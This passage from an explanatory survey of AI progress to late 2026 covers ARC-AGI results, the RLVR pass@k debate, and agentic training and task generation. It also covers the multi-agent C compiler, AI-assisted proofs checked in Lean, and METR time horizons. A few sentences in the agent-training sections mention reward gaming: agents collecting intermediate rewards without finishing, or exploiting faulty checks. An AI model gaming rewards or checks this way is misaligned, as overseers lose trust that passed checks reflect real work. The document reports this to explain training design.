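The released o3 scored under 3% on the next version, ARC-AGI-2, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public with no special training had solved each puzzle. The best entry in the 2025 competition reached 24%, at $0.20 per task. On 4 December 2026 the foundation announced Yi-Chia Chen's winning score of 91.25%, and three other teams also passed 85% (Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*; EconoTimes (2026), in *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*). These systems run without internet access on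 limited hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an open model and four graphics processors. Reinforcement learning is only one of the many methods it uses, along with agents that write programs to transform the grids, test them and revise the answers.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games that come without rules or a stated goal. A score of 100% means completing every level with no more actions than a human baseline for first-time players, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, explain. The best verified score on the partly private games was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July. It has since risen steeply:

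| Model | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 81.2% | not given |

In the standard scaffold, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. These two settings had already tripled GPT-5.6's scores in July, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Some of the early failures therefore came from discarding the model's reasoning after every move.

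More reasoning can sometimes lower the total cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the standard scaffold, the model scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. With more reasoning, it needed fewer moves and therefore fewer runs. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

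### New abilities, or old ones more often?

A model that goes from 15.6% to 77.9% has obviously improved, but it might only be producing solutions more often that its base model could already produce occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. (The pass^k of τ-bench instead requires success in every attempt.) For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance of at least one success is

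$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The paper compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), mostly on mathematics. The trained models scored higher when $k$, the number of attempts at each problem, was small. As $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

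An invented case with two problems shows how the curves can cross:

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 80% | 0.1% | 40% | 61% |

The trained model is nearly four times as accurate on the first try, but it now solves problem B so rarely that it usually fails in all 256 attempts.

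Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' results. Yue and colleagues read a base model's solutions to 25 elementary problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. It also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this check covered only two problems. By contrast, distillation, which trains a small model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised pass@k at every value of k tested. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes models more efficient at finding solutions they could already reach, but adds no fundamentally new reasoning.

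This matters less for users than it may seem, because pass@256 counts a problem as solved even if 255 of the 256 answers are wrong, and somebody still has to find the right one. Yue and colleagues used pass@256 to find the limits of a model's ability, but it is a poor measure of how useful the model is.

A stronger reply is that combining old skills can amount to a new one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR makes a model better at small sub-tasks it could already do, which lets it produce long solutions that were previously absent. Suppose a solution has eight steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would find the whole solution about once in 100 million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model would find the whole solution about 43% of the time.

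The amount and kind of training also matter. In the run that Yue and colleagues used to compare algorithms, the model trained on 2,000 problems, with eight attempts at each per round. R1-Zero trained on roughly 208,000 problems, judging by DeepSeek's figures. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training has two phases. In the first, training reinforces solutions that already work, which may narrow the range of problems the model can solve. In the second, the model explores less likely solutions and the range grows. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result.

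Several experiments from 2026 support the view that training can widen the range of problems a model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that a noticeable fraction of the problems a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. Training on only the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the base model's, whereas training on problems the model already solved often lowered it. A model can therefore learn to solve some new problems while solving fewer overall. But failing 256 times does not prove that a model cannot solve a problem, since a model with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time.

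The effect of reinforcement learning also seems to depend on the model it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on examples raised first-try accuracy but lowered pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 tries. Applied directly to a base model, it raised both. The starting point can't fully explain the decline, though, because Yue and colleagues also started from base models in their mathematics experiments and still found one.

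*KARL* (2026) trained an agent for knowledge tasks and found that it did better in two attempts than its starting model did in 16. This is limited evidence that training added new abilities, because raising the success rate on a problem from 1% to 50% would have the same effect. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the starting model often overtook the trained one only after far more than 16 attempts. However, *KARL* also reports solutions to problems that the starting model had not solved at all.

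On the other side, Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training. First-try accuracy on school mathematics rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They also tried to detect planted reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity, which got no easier as training went on. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge. That is reasonable for most of these problems, but pass@256 rose here, whereas Yue and colleagues saw it fall. A gain of three points on a very small model also doesn't establish whether the conclusion holds for larger ones.

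The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that training makes solutions more frequent on problems where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of its ability. This fits most of the results and follows from the algorithm, since a group in which every attempt fails has no advantages for the model to learn from. Most of the experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones, so it remains uncertain how far very large training runs can extend that limit.

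Neither outcome supports the claim that next-token prediction severely limits what models can do. If Yue and colleagues are right, models trained only to predict text could already solve hard competition problems, but not reliably.

### Do reasoning models collapse on harder puzzles?

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple tested models on puzzles that they gradually enlarged by adding discs, checkers, blocks or travellers crossing a river. They compared reasoning models with similar models that did not reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to zero. The researchers took this as a fundamental limit that long chains of thought only postpone.

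*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected to the design. Some of the puzzles had no solution, so no answer could have scored. Others required more output than a model could produce. The number of moves is also a poor measure of difficulty, because a long solution may repeat a simple rule while a short one may take a lot of searching.

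The Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs, illustrates the last two objections. With $n$ discs, the shortest solution has $2^n-1$ moves. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves, and DeepSeek-R1's attempts were limited to 32,768 tokens during the first round of reinforcement learning. A model could not have written out the full list within that limit, however well it understood the puzzle. But ten discs take only 1,023 moves, which would fit easily, so the length limit cannot explain failures on puzzles of that size.

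Accumulating errors are another possible cause. At 99.9% reliability per move, the formula $p^n$ gives a success rate that falls off very suddenly:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 0.03% |

The model in this table is equally good at every size, but a graph of its scores would look like a collapse in reasoning. The comment recommends accepting other forms of solution, to test whether a model knows a method separately from whether it can carry it out. A model could write a short program that prints the moves, and an agent with a code tool could run it.

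The objections weaken Apple's explanation more than its observation. Reasoning models do fail on large enough puzzles, but in the later planning tests with blocks, they did not start to fail until the puzzles were so large that few people would finish them without a mistake.

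## 2025 to 2026: agents that work for hours and days

DeepSeek-R1 learned from questions it could answer in a single piece of text, without looking anything up or running code. During 2025, developers extended the same kind of reinforcement learning to agents, which may open files, run commands and read web pages hundreds of times before they produce anything to score. In early 2026, a team of agents worked on one piece of software for two weeks. By November, a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

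### Rewarding a whole run

In an agent's run, the model's output alternates with the results that tools return. Call the task $q$, the model's output at step $t$ $a_t$, and the tool's result $o_t$. When the run ends, a program checks the outcome, for example by running tests on the edited code, and gives the whole run one score. Leaving out the clipping and the penalty for drift, training then moves the parameters in the direction

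$$\sum_i A_i\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid q,a_{i,1},o_{i,1},\dots,a_{i,t-1},o_{i,t-1})$$

Each $\nabla$ term is the change in the parameters that would make one output more likely, given everything before it. $A_i$ is the advantage of run $i$, which can be computed as it was for R1, by comparing the run's score with the scores of other runs at the same task. The model did not write the tool results, so they appear only as context and have no $\nabla$ terms of their own.

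As in R1's training, every step of a run gets the same credit or blame, so training discourages a command that found the right file if the run later fails. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It is worse for agents because their runs involve many more separate decisions and take longer to produce a result.

Suppose that at one step the model opens one of two files, each half the time, and the right choice raises the chance of passing from 40% to 60%. One run is weak evidence about which file was right, because so much else affects the score. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence (a difference of two standard errors) takes roughly 100 runs. If the right choice raises the chance by only two percentage points, it takes about 10,000.

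A more precise method estimates the chance of success before and after each step, and credits the step with the difference:

$$A_t=V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history before step $t$ and $V$ is the chance of success from there. If seven out of ten continuations from before a step succeed, but only two out of ten from after it, the step gets −0.5. Measuring $V$ by continuing the run takes a lot of compute, since ten continuations from every point in a 100-step run take about 50,000 further steps. A second network can predict $V$ with less compute, but its mistakes then affect the signal. Developers can also reward intermediate achievements, such as finding the right file, but the agent may learn to collect these rewards without finishing the job.

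Long tasks also make it more likely that every run in a group fails and the model learns nothing. Training therefore needs many tasks of about the right difficulty, each with a reliable way to check the result.

### Where the tasks come from

An agent also needs an environment, meaning the files, databases, websites and tools it can act on. Developers must be able to reset this environment for the next run. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a model with downloadable weights, describes two ways to produce environments in bulk.

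One way to build coding environments for agents is to start from recorded software fixes, as SWE-bench does. An agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 set up each project so its code would run, producing tens of thousands of environments in languages including Python, Java, C++ and Go.

The other way is to have an agent invent the task. Given a category such as planning a trip, the agent collects data from the internet and stores it in a database. It writes a set of tools for querying the data, then a task, a solution, and a function that checks solutions. The solution can use logic and call the tools but cannot read the database directly, which guarantees that an agent with the same tools could solve the task. The agent then makes the task harder step by step, updating the solution and the checking function each time. DeepSeek built 1,827 environments this way.

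Travel planning suits this method because checking a plan is much easier than finding one. Choosing a hotel, a restaurant and an attraction for each of three days, from 20 of each, gives 512 billion possible itineraries. A program can almost instantly check each one against a budget and a rule about repeats.

Castellani, Ye and colleagues went further and used language models to simulate the tools themselves. *SynthTools* (2025) provides 73,883 tools in 6,800 environments, with 79,925 checkable tasks. Training Qwen3 models on recorded runs from these tasks improved their scores on several tests of tool use, including some with real services. The gains with real services are encouraging because a simulated booking system may not behave like a real one, but the researchers conclude only that the skill may transfer to some real environments.

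Tasks produced this way can contain errors. A faulty check does more damage in training than in a benchmark, because training pushes the model towards whatever the check accepts. DeepSeek's later report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), treats a task as three parts that must be consistent (problem, environment and verification system). Several agents attempt each task, and a separate agent inspects their runs for factual errors, checks that don't match the description, and ways to cheat. If it finds any, a repair agent fixes them, adjusts scoring points that are too easy or too hard, and sends the task back for another inspection. DeepSeek also turns failures reported by its own employees into environments where the model can practise. People still supply some of the material, but models now do much of the work of writing tasks and marking the results.

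A research report can't be graded against a single correct answer. *QUEST* (2026), an open recipe for training agents that search the web and write reports with citations, builds its training data around rubric trees, which are scoring guides that break broad criteria into progressively narrower ones. It fine-tunes models on examples before a final stage of reinforcement learning. Across eight benchmarks, its largest model came close to closed commercial agents and beat some of them.

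### Keeping a long run going

Even a well-trained model can process only one context window at a time. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 200,000-token window is full after 200 steps. The scaffold can then prompt the model to summarise its history and continue from the summary.

Summarising also saves money. If the scaffold resends the full history at every step, the model processes 20.1 million tokens over 200 steps. Replacing the history with a 5,000-token summary every 50 steps cuts the total to about 5.9 million. A summary can leave out something the agent needs later, such as the exact wording of an error. Still, condensing the history helped to triple GPT-5.6's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

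An agent can avoid some of this loss by keeping notes in files. It can record what it has tried and what remains to be done, then reread the notes later, even after its context has been cleared.

A third method is delegation. The main agent writes a brief for a subagent, which starts with an empty context, does the work, and returns a short report. If ten subagents each read 100,000 tokens and return 1,000, the main agent reads 10,000 tokens instead of a million. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is the transcript of one such subagent, part of a larger attempt at a mathematics problem. The main Claude agent gave the subagent an idea to develop and needed only the outcome. The subagent worked for three and a half hours and made 53 tool calls. It found that the idea did not work, then used the same mathematical object in a way the brief had not suggested.

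None of this helps much unless the agent can check its progress. In 2023, AutoGPT could use files and run in a loop, but it usually had no way to check its work. Agents can check code by running tests, so software was the natural place to try much longer runs.

### A compiler in two weeks

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described how 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a C compiler from scratch. A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can execute. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted one that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system and among the most demanding C programs in use.

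The scaffold was a few lines of code that ran Claude in a loop, starting a new session with the same prompt whenever the last one ended. An agent once shut down its own loop by accident. Every session began with an empty context, so the agents relied on progress files and the project's history. No agent was in charge, and each claimed a piece of work by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same piece, the version-control system made the second choose another.

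| | Whole project | Average per session |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | nearly 2,000 | – |
| Input tokens | 2 billion | about 1 million |
| Output tokens | 140 million | about 70,000 |
| Cost | just under $20,000 | about $10 |

The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines, so it cost about 20 cents a line. The agents wrote about 1,400 tokens for each of those lines, so most of their output must have been commands, reasoning, notes and discarded code.

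The agents wrote the compiler, while Carlini put most of his effort into the environment they worked in. He found test suites, wrote checking programs, and added new tests when the agents made a new kind of mistake. He warned that the checks had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem. The tests printed only a few lines and wrote the rest to log files, to save space in the agents' context. Since Claude cannot tell how much time has passed and would spend hours running tests, he added an option to run only 1% or 10% of them. Late in the project, when new features kept breaking old ones, he added stricter automatic checks on every change.

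At first, each agent could pick a different failing test. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task, and all 16 agents kept finding the same bug, fixing it, and overwriting one another's work. This was a version of the credit assignment problem, since each build gave only one pass or fail for thousands of files. Carlini solved it by compiling most of the kernel with GCC, the standard open-source compiler, and only a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files weren't causing the problem. If it failed, some of them could be switched back to GCC and the test repeated. With a single bad file among a thousand, halving the number of possible files each time would find it in about ten builds. This let the agents work on different bugs at the same time.

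The compiler built a working Linux 6.9 for three families of processor, as well as the database SQLite and the game Doom, and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. It also had serious defects:

- It could not produce the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors (the kind in most PCs) within the size limit. Its output was over 60 kilobytes, against a limit of 32, so it called GCC for that part.
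- Its own assembler and linker, the programs that turn compiled code into a finished executable, were still faulty, and Carlini used GCC's in the demonstration.
- With every optimisation switched on, it produced slower code than GCC with every optimisation switched off.
- Some projects would not compile, and attempts to fix the remaining problems often broke something that had worked.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes him as saying that it resembles "a competent textbook implementation" more than an experimental research compiler. That seems about right. The agents had no internet access, but Claude's training text almost certainly included the source code of existing compilers, and few kinds of program have such thorough tests. The project is strong evidence that agents can keep making progress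 on a large program for two weeks, but weaker evidence about work where nobody has written down what a correct result looks like.

Carlini had given the same project to earlier models. The first Claude Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 came out less than three months later.

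### From research tools to delegated work

Ordinary users got access to these abilities through a series of products. In February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, an agent that spends up to half an hour searching and reading web pages before it writes a report with citations. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Later that month, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, which works in a programmer's command line, where it can read a project, edit files and run tests.

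OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could call tools in the middle of its chain of thought. It could search for a missing fact, run a calculation on the result and then continue reasoning, while the first version of o1 had only its training and the prompt to work from. In May, OpenAI introduced a coding agent called Codex that worked on its own copy of a project on OpenAI's computers, so a programmer could hand over several tasks at once and look at the results later.

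Carlini describes the same history from a programmer's perspective. Early models autocompleted the line being typed. Later ones wrote a whole function from its description. Claude Code then let programmers work alongside an agent, though it usually worked for only seconds or minutes before the programmer gave the next instruction.

Many programmers say the next change came with the models released between November 2025 and February 2026, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, for example, wrote in January 2026 that he had done about 80% of his coding by hand and with autocomplete in November, and that agents were doing about 80% of it by December. Such reports show how people chose to work, but not how often the delegated work was good enough or how long a task agents could complete. Researchers have tried to measure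 task length directly.

By December 2026, the strongest public models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 family. All can run as agents for long periods, and the companies also have stronger unreleased models.

### Mathematics, from contest problems to open ones

Solving an open problem in mathematics is clearer evidence that a model can produce something new than writing a C compiler is, because the model can't have copied the proof from its training data. A skeptic can reasonably say that a C compiler recombines things people had already written.

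In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Both scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, and people marked them. The problems were new, but the people who set them already knew the solutions.

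A year later, models were settling open questions. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture was that if the Jacobian determinant of a map built from polynomials, a measure of how the map stretches space, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. Another mathematician had suggested the problem to Alpöge, and several more verified the answer.

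The following month, a person who was not a mathematician started a run on the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann zeta function begins as the sum

$$\zeta(s)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^{s}}$$

and mathematicians extend it to values of $s$ for which the sum itself makes no sense. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where the function equals zero. Apart from some well-understood ones, it places them all on a single vertical line, where the real part of $s$ is ½. These zeros control how the prime numbers are spread out. If the hypothesis holds, the standard estimate of 37.6 billion primes below a trillion can be off by at most about 1.1 million, and a similar guarantee applies however far one counts.

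Jarred Sumner, an engineer at Anthropic, asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic, the model tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 commands, tested ideas numerically against known zeros, and reviewed one another's work. Sumner supplied no mathematics and mostly sent messages such as "keep going". The run did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%. The proof relied heavily on published work by people, combining recent results from several mathematicians with a paper from 2000. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then checked the argument.

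Claude also helped to write that proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Each step of a Lean proof must follow from fixed logical rules, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. This check is more reliable than software tests, since a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong. An agent can submit an attempt, read the error and try again without waiting for a person. Also in August, a team of Claude agents took eleven days to translate a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s, into Lean. According to Anthropic, people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

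#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned a basic logic problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions such as "$x$ is true, or $y$ is true, or $z$ is false", each with at most three variables, and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Trying every choice for $n$ variables takes about $2^n$ steps. Faster methods existed, but all of them still took $2^{\delta n}$ steps for some fixed $\delta$ above zero, and the hypothesis was that every possible method would too.

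The new algorithms take $2^{o(n)}$ steps, so the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of $n$ as $n$ grows. For example, if the exponent is $\sqrt n$, it is 100 when $n$ is 10,000. But $2^{\sqrt n}$ still grows faster than any fixed power of $n$, so results of this kind do not settle P versus NP, which asks whether such problems can be solved in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of $n$. They do remove the basis for many proofs that other problems are hard, because those proofs assumed the hypothesis.

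Anthropic's paper says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, and that people got involved afterwards. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called its manuscripts a form of "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to work out what the manuscripts meant.

Both companies supplied Lean proofs, but a Lean proof verifies only the theorem as written in Lean. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced. It also quotes Anthropic acknowledging that AI models, rather than a mechanical check, compared its Lean proof with the printed one. This gap in verification matters to anyone who wants to learn the argument from the printed version. It matters less for whether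 the hypothesis is false, especially since a much simpler refutation was available within a month, as Cook (2026) noted in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

Another result in the same field followed on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. It compares two quantities that look almost the same. For a table of four numbers with $a, b$ in the top row and $c, d$ below,

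$$\det=ad-bc\qquad\qquad \text{perm}=ad+bc$$

For larger tables, the determinant and the permanent both add up a product for every way of choosing one number from each row and column. A table with 20 rows has over two quintillion of these products. The determinant gives half of them a minus sign, which allows so much cancellation that a computer can find the determinant in a few thousand operations. The new proofs establish that no comparable shortcut using only additions and multiplications exists for the permanent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that both proofs have versions in Lean.

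#### The Riemann hypothesis

Three days earlier, Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which he had guided much more closely than Sumner had guided the August run. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge says that he chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting and found the right place to apply them. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Alpöge and Claude built partly on a result that OpenAI had announced on 6 October, and they had a proof by 16 November. By contrast, most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine article summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

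Claude's attempts to write out this proof came to more than 250,000 pages, too many for anyone to check by reading, so Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean instead. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have written in total.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) Their checks guarded against four different ways in which such a proof might fail:

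| Possible failure | Check |
|---|---|
| The formal statement doesn't say what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis | Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib |
| The code doesn't run | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result |
| The code proves something else | Two programs compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Lean itself has a fault that the proof exploits | Several independent checkers, in different programming languages, accepted an exported copy |

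The third check is needed because Lean lets authors define their own terms. A file could redefine "zero" in a way that makes the hypothesis trivially true, and the kernel would accept every step. Two of the checkers used for the fourth check have a formal proof, relative to ordinary set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

People therefore had to trust only a short statement they could read and a few programs they could examine. This is stronger evidence that the theorem is true than ordinary refereeing, in which a few experts read a long argument and may miss a mistake. But it gives mathematicians very little of what they usually want from a proof. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Maksym Radziwill of New York University complained that the proof "doesn't answer" why the hypothesis is true, and called parts of Alpöge's four-page announcement nonsensical.

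On the day of the announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil also posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months and thought it looked good so far. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models.

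## 2025 to 2026: measuring progress by the length of task completed

The C compiler and the proofs are individual successes on projects that people chose, so they are little guide to how often an agent would succeed at another project of the same size. Benchmarks give a success rate, but each covers a fairly narrow range of difficulty and eventually stops being useful, as SWE-bench did in under three years. None of them can measure GPT-2, from 2019, and a 2026 model on the same scale.

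In March 2025, the nonprofit METR proposed measuring models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes the puzzle that led to this measure. Models were improving very quickly in some sense, yet they could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. They mostly seemed to have the knowledge for each step but to struggle with stringing many steps together.

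### Timing people, then running agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks. Ninety-seven are software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are eight-hour research problems in machine learning. To measure models from before 2023, the researchers wrote the other 66, which take between 1 and 30 seconds.

| Human time | Example |
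|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Choose which of four file names belongs to a shell script |
| 1 minute | Find a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Work out conversion rules from example files and write a program that applies them |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor |

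The human times came from professionals with an average of about five years' experience, who made over 800 timed attempts lasting 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. This leaves out failed attempts, which made up almost half of the attempts at tasks other than the 66 very short ones. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves because they had no usable human times for them.

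Each model then attempted every task about eight times in a scaffold, and a program marked the results. For tasks scored on a scale, the researchers set a pass mark that matched human performance. They gave less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so a family of 16 counted as much as four unrelated tasks.

The time a task took humans predicted its difficulty for models quite well, as it must for the scale to make sense. Averaged over all the models, the success rate fell steadily as the logarithm of human time rose, with an $R^2$ of about 0.8.

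### From success rates to a horizon

For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its results:

$$p=\sigma\big(\beta(\log h-\log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the length of the task, and $\sigma$ again turns any number into a probability. Each model has its own fitted values of $h$ and $\beta$, where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon $h$ is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%, because the bracket is zero when $t$ equals $h$.

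With natural logarithms and $\beta=1$, a model with a horizon of 120 minutes has a predicted 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task, because the difference between the logarithms is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. For an eight-hour task, the difference is about −1.39 and the predicted chance is 20%.

| Length of task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 96% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
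| 8 hours | 20% |
| 40 hours | 5% |

This model's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were one-sixth to one-quarter as long as their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a $\beta$ between about 0.8 and 1. At 99% reliability, the model in the table has a horizon of 73 seconds. A 99% horizon would be more useful to people who want to rely on an agent, but according to METR's running page of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

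The curve's shape also bears on the old argument that errors compound. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by one horizon, so an agent with a two-hour horizon completes only 6% of eight-hour tasks, rather than the 20% implied by the curve above. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both curves to results on a set of mathematical programming problems, and they gave nearly the same ranking of models and similar horizons. METR's data seem to fit the gentler curve better, though. A constant rate of mistakes would make the 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, but METR found it was four to six times shorter.

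One likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary a lot in how hard they are for a model. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So whether a model with a "50% chance" on two-hour tasks succeeds depends partly on which task it is given. This is closer to the invented customer-service agent that always handles some requests than to the one that might fail on any of them.

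### From two seconds to more than sixteen hours

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the first paper's suite from 170 tasks to 228 and removed or repaired tasks that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on. The time horizons measured for the same models changed, some by a lot, so it matters which suite a figure comes from.

| Model | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval, 1.1 |
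|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 min | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| o3 (April 2025) | 110 min | 121 min | 74–201 min |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min | 2–8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 3–12 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | – | about 12 h | 5–66 h |
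| Claude Mythos Preview (measured May 2026) | – | over 16 h | not reliable |

The revised version of the first paper gives 110 minutes for o3, while METR's later comparison of the two suites lists 94 minutes for o3 on the old tasks. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

From GPT-2 to o3, the horizon grew about 3,300-fold, or nearly 12 doublings, in just over six years. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and got a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate. The researchers trusted the slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction. They also noticed that o3 was above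 the line by more than chance would explain, and suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024.

METR's figures from January 2026 supported that suggestion, but they also depended on the tasks:

| Models included | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, 1.1 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold on both |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold or 6.9-fold |
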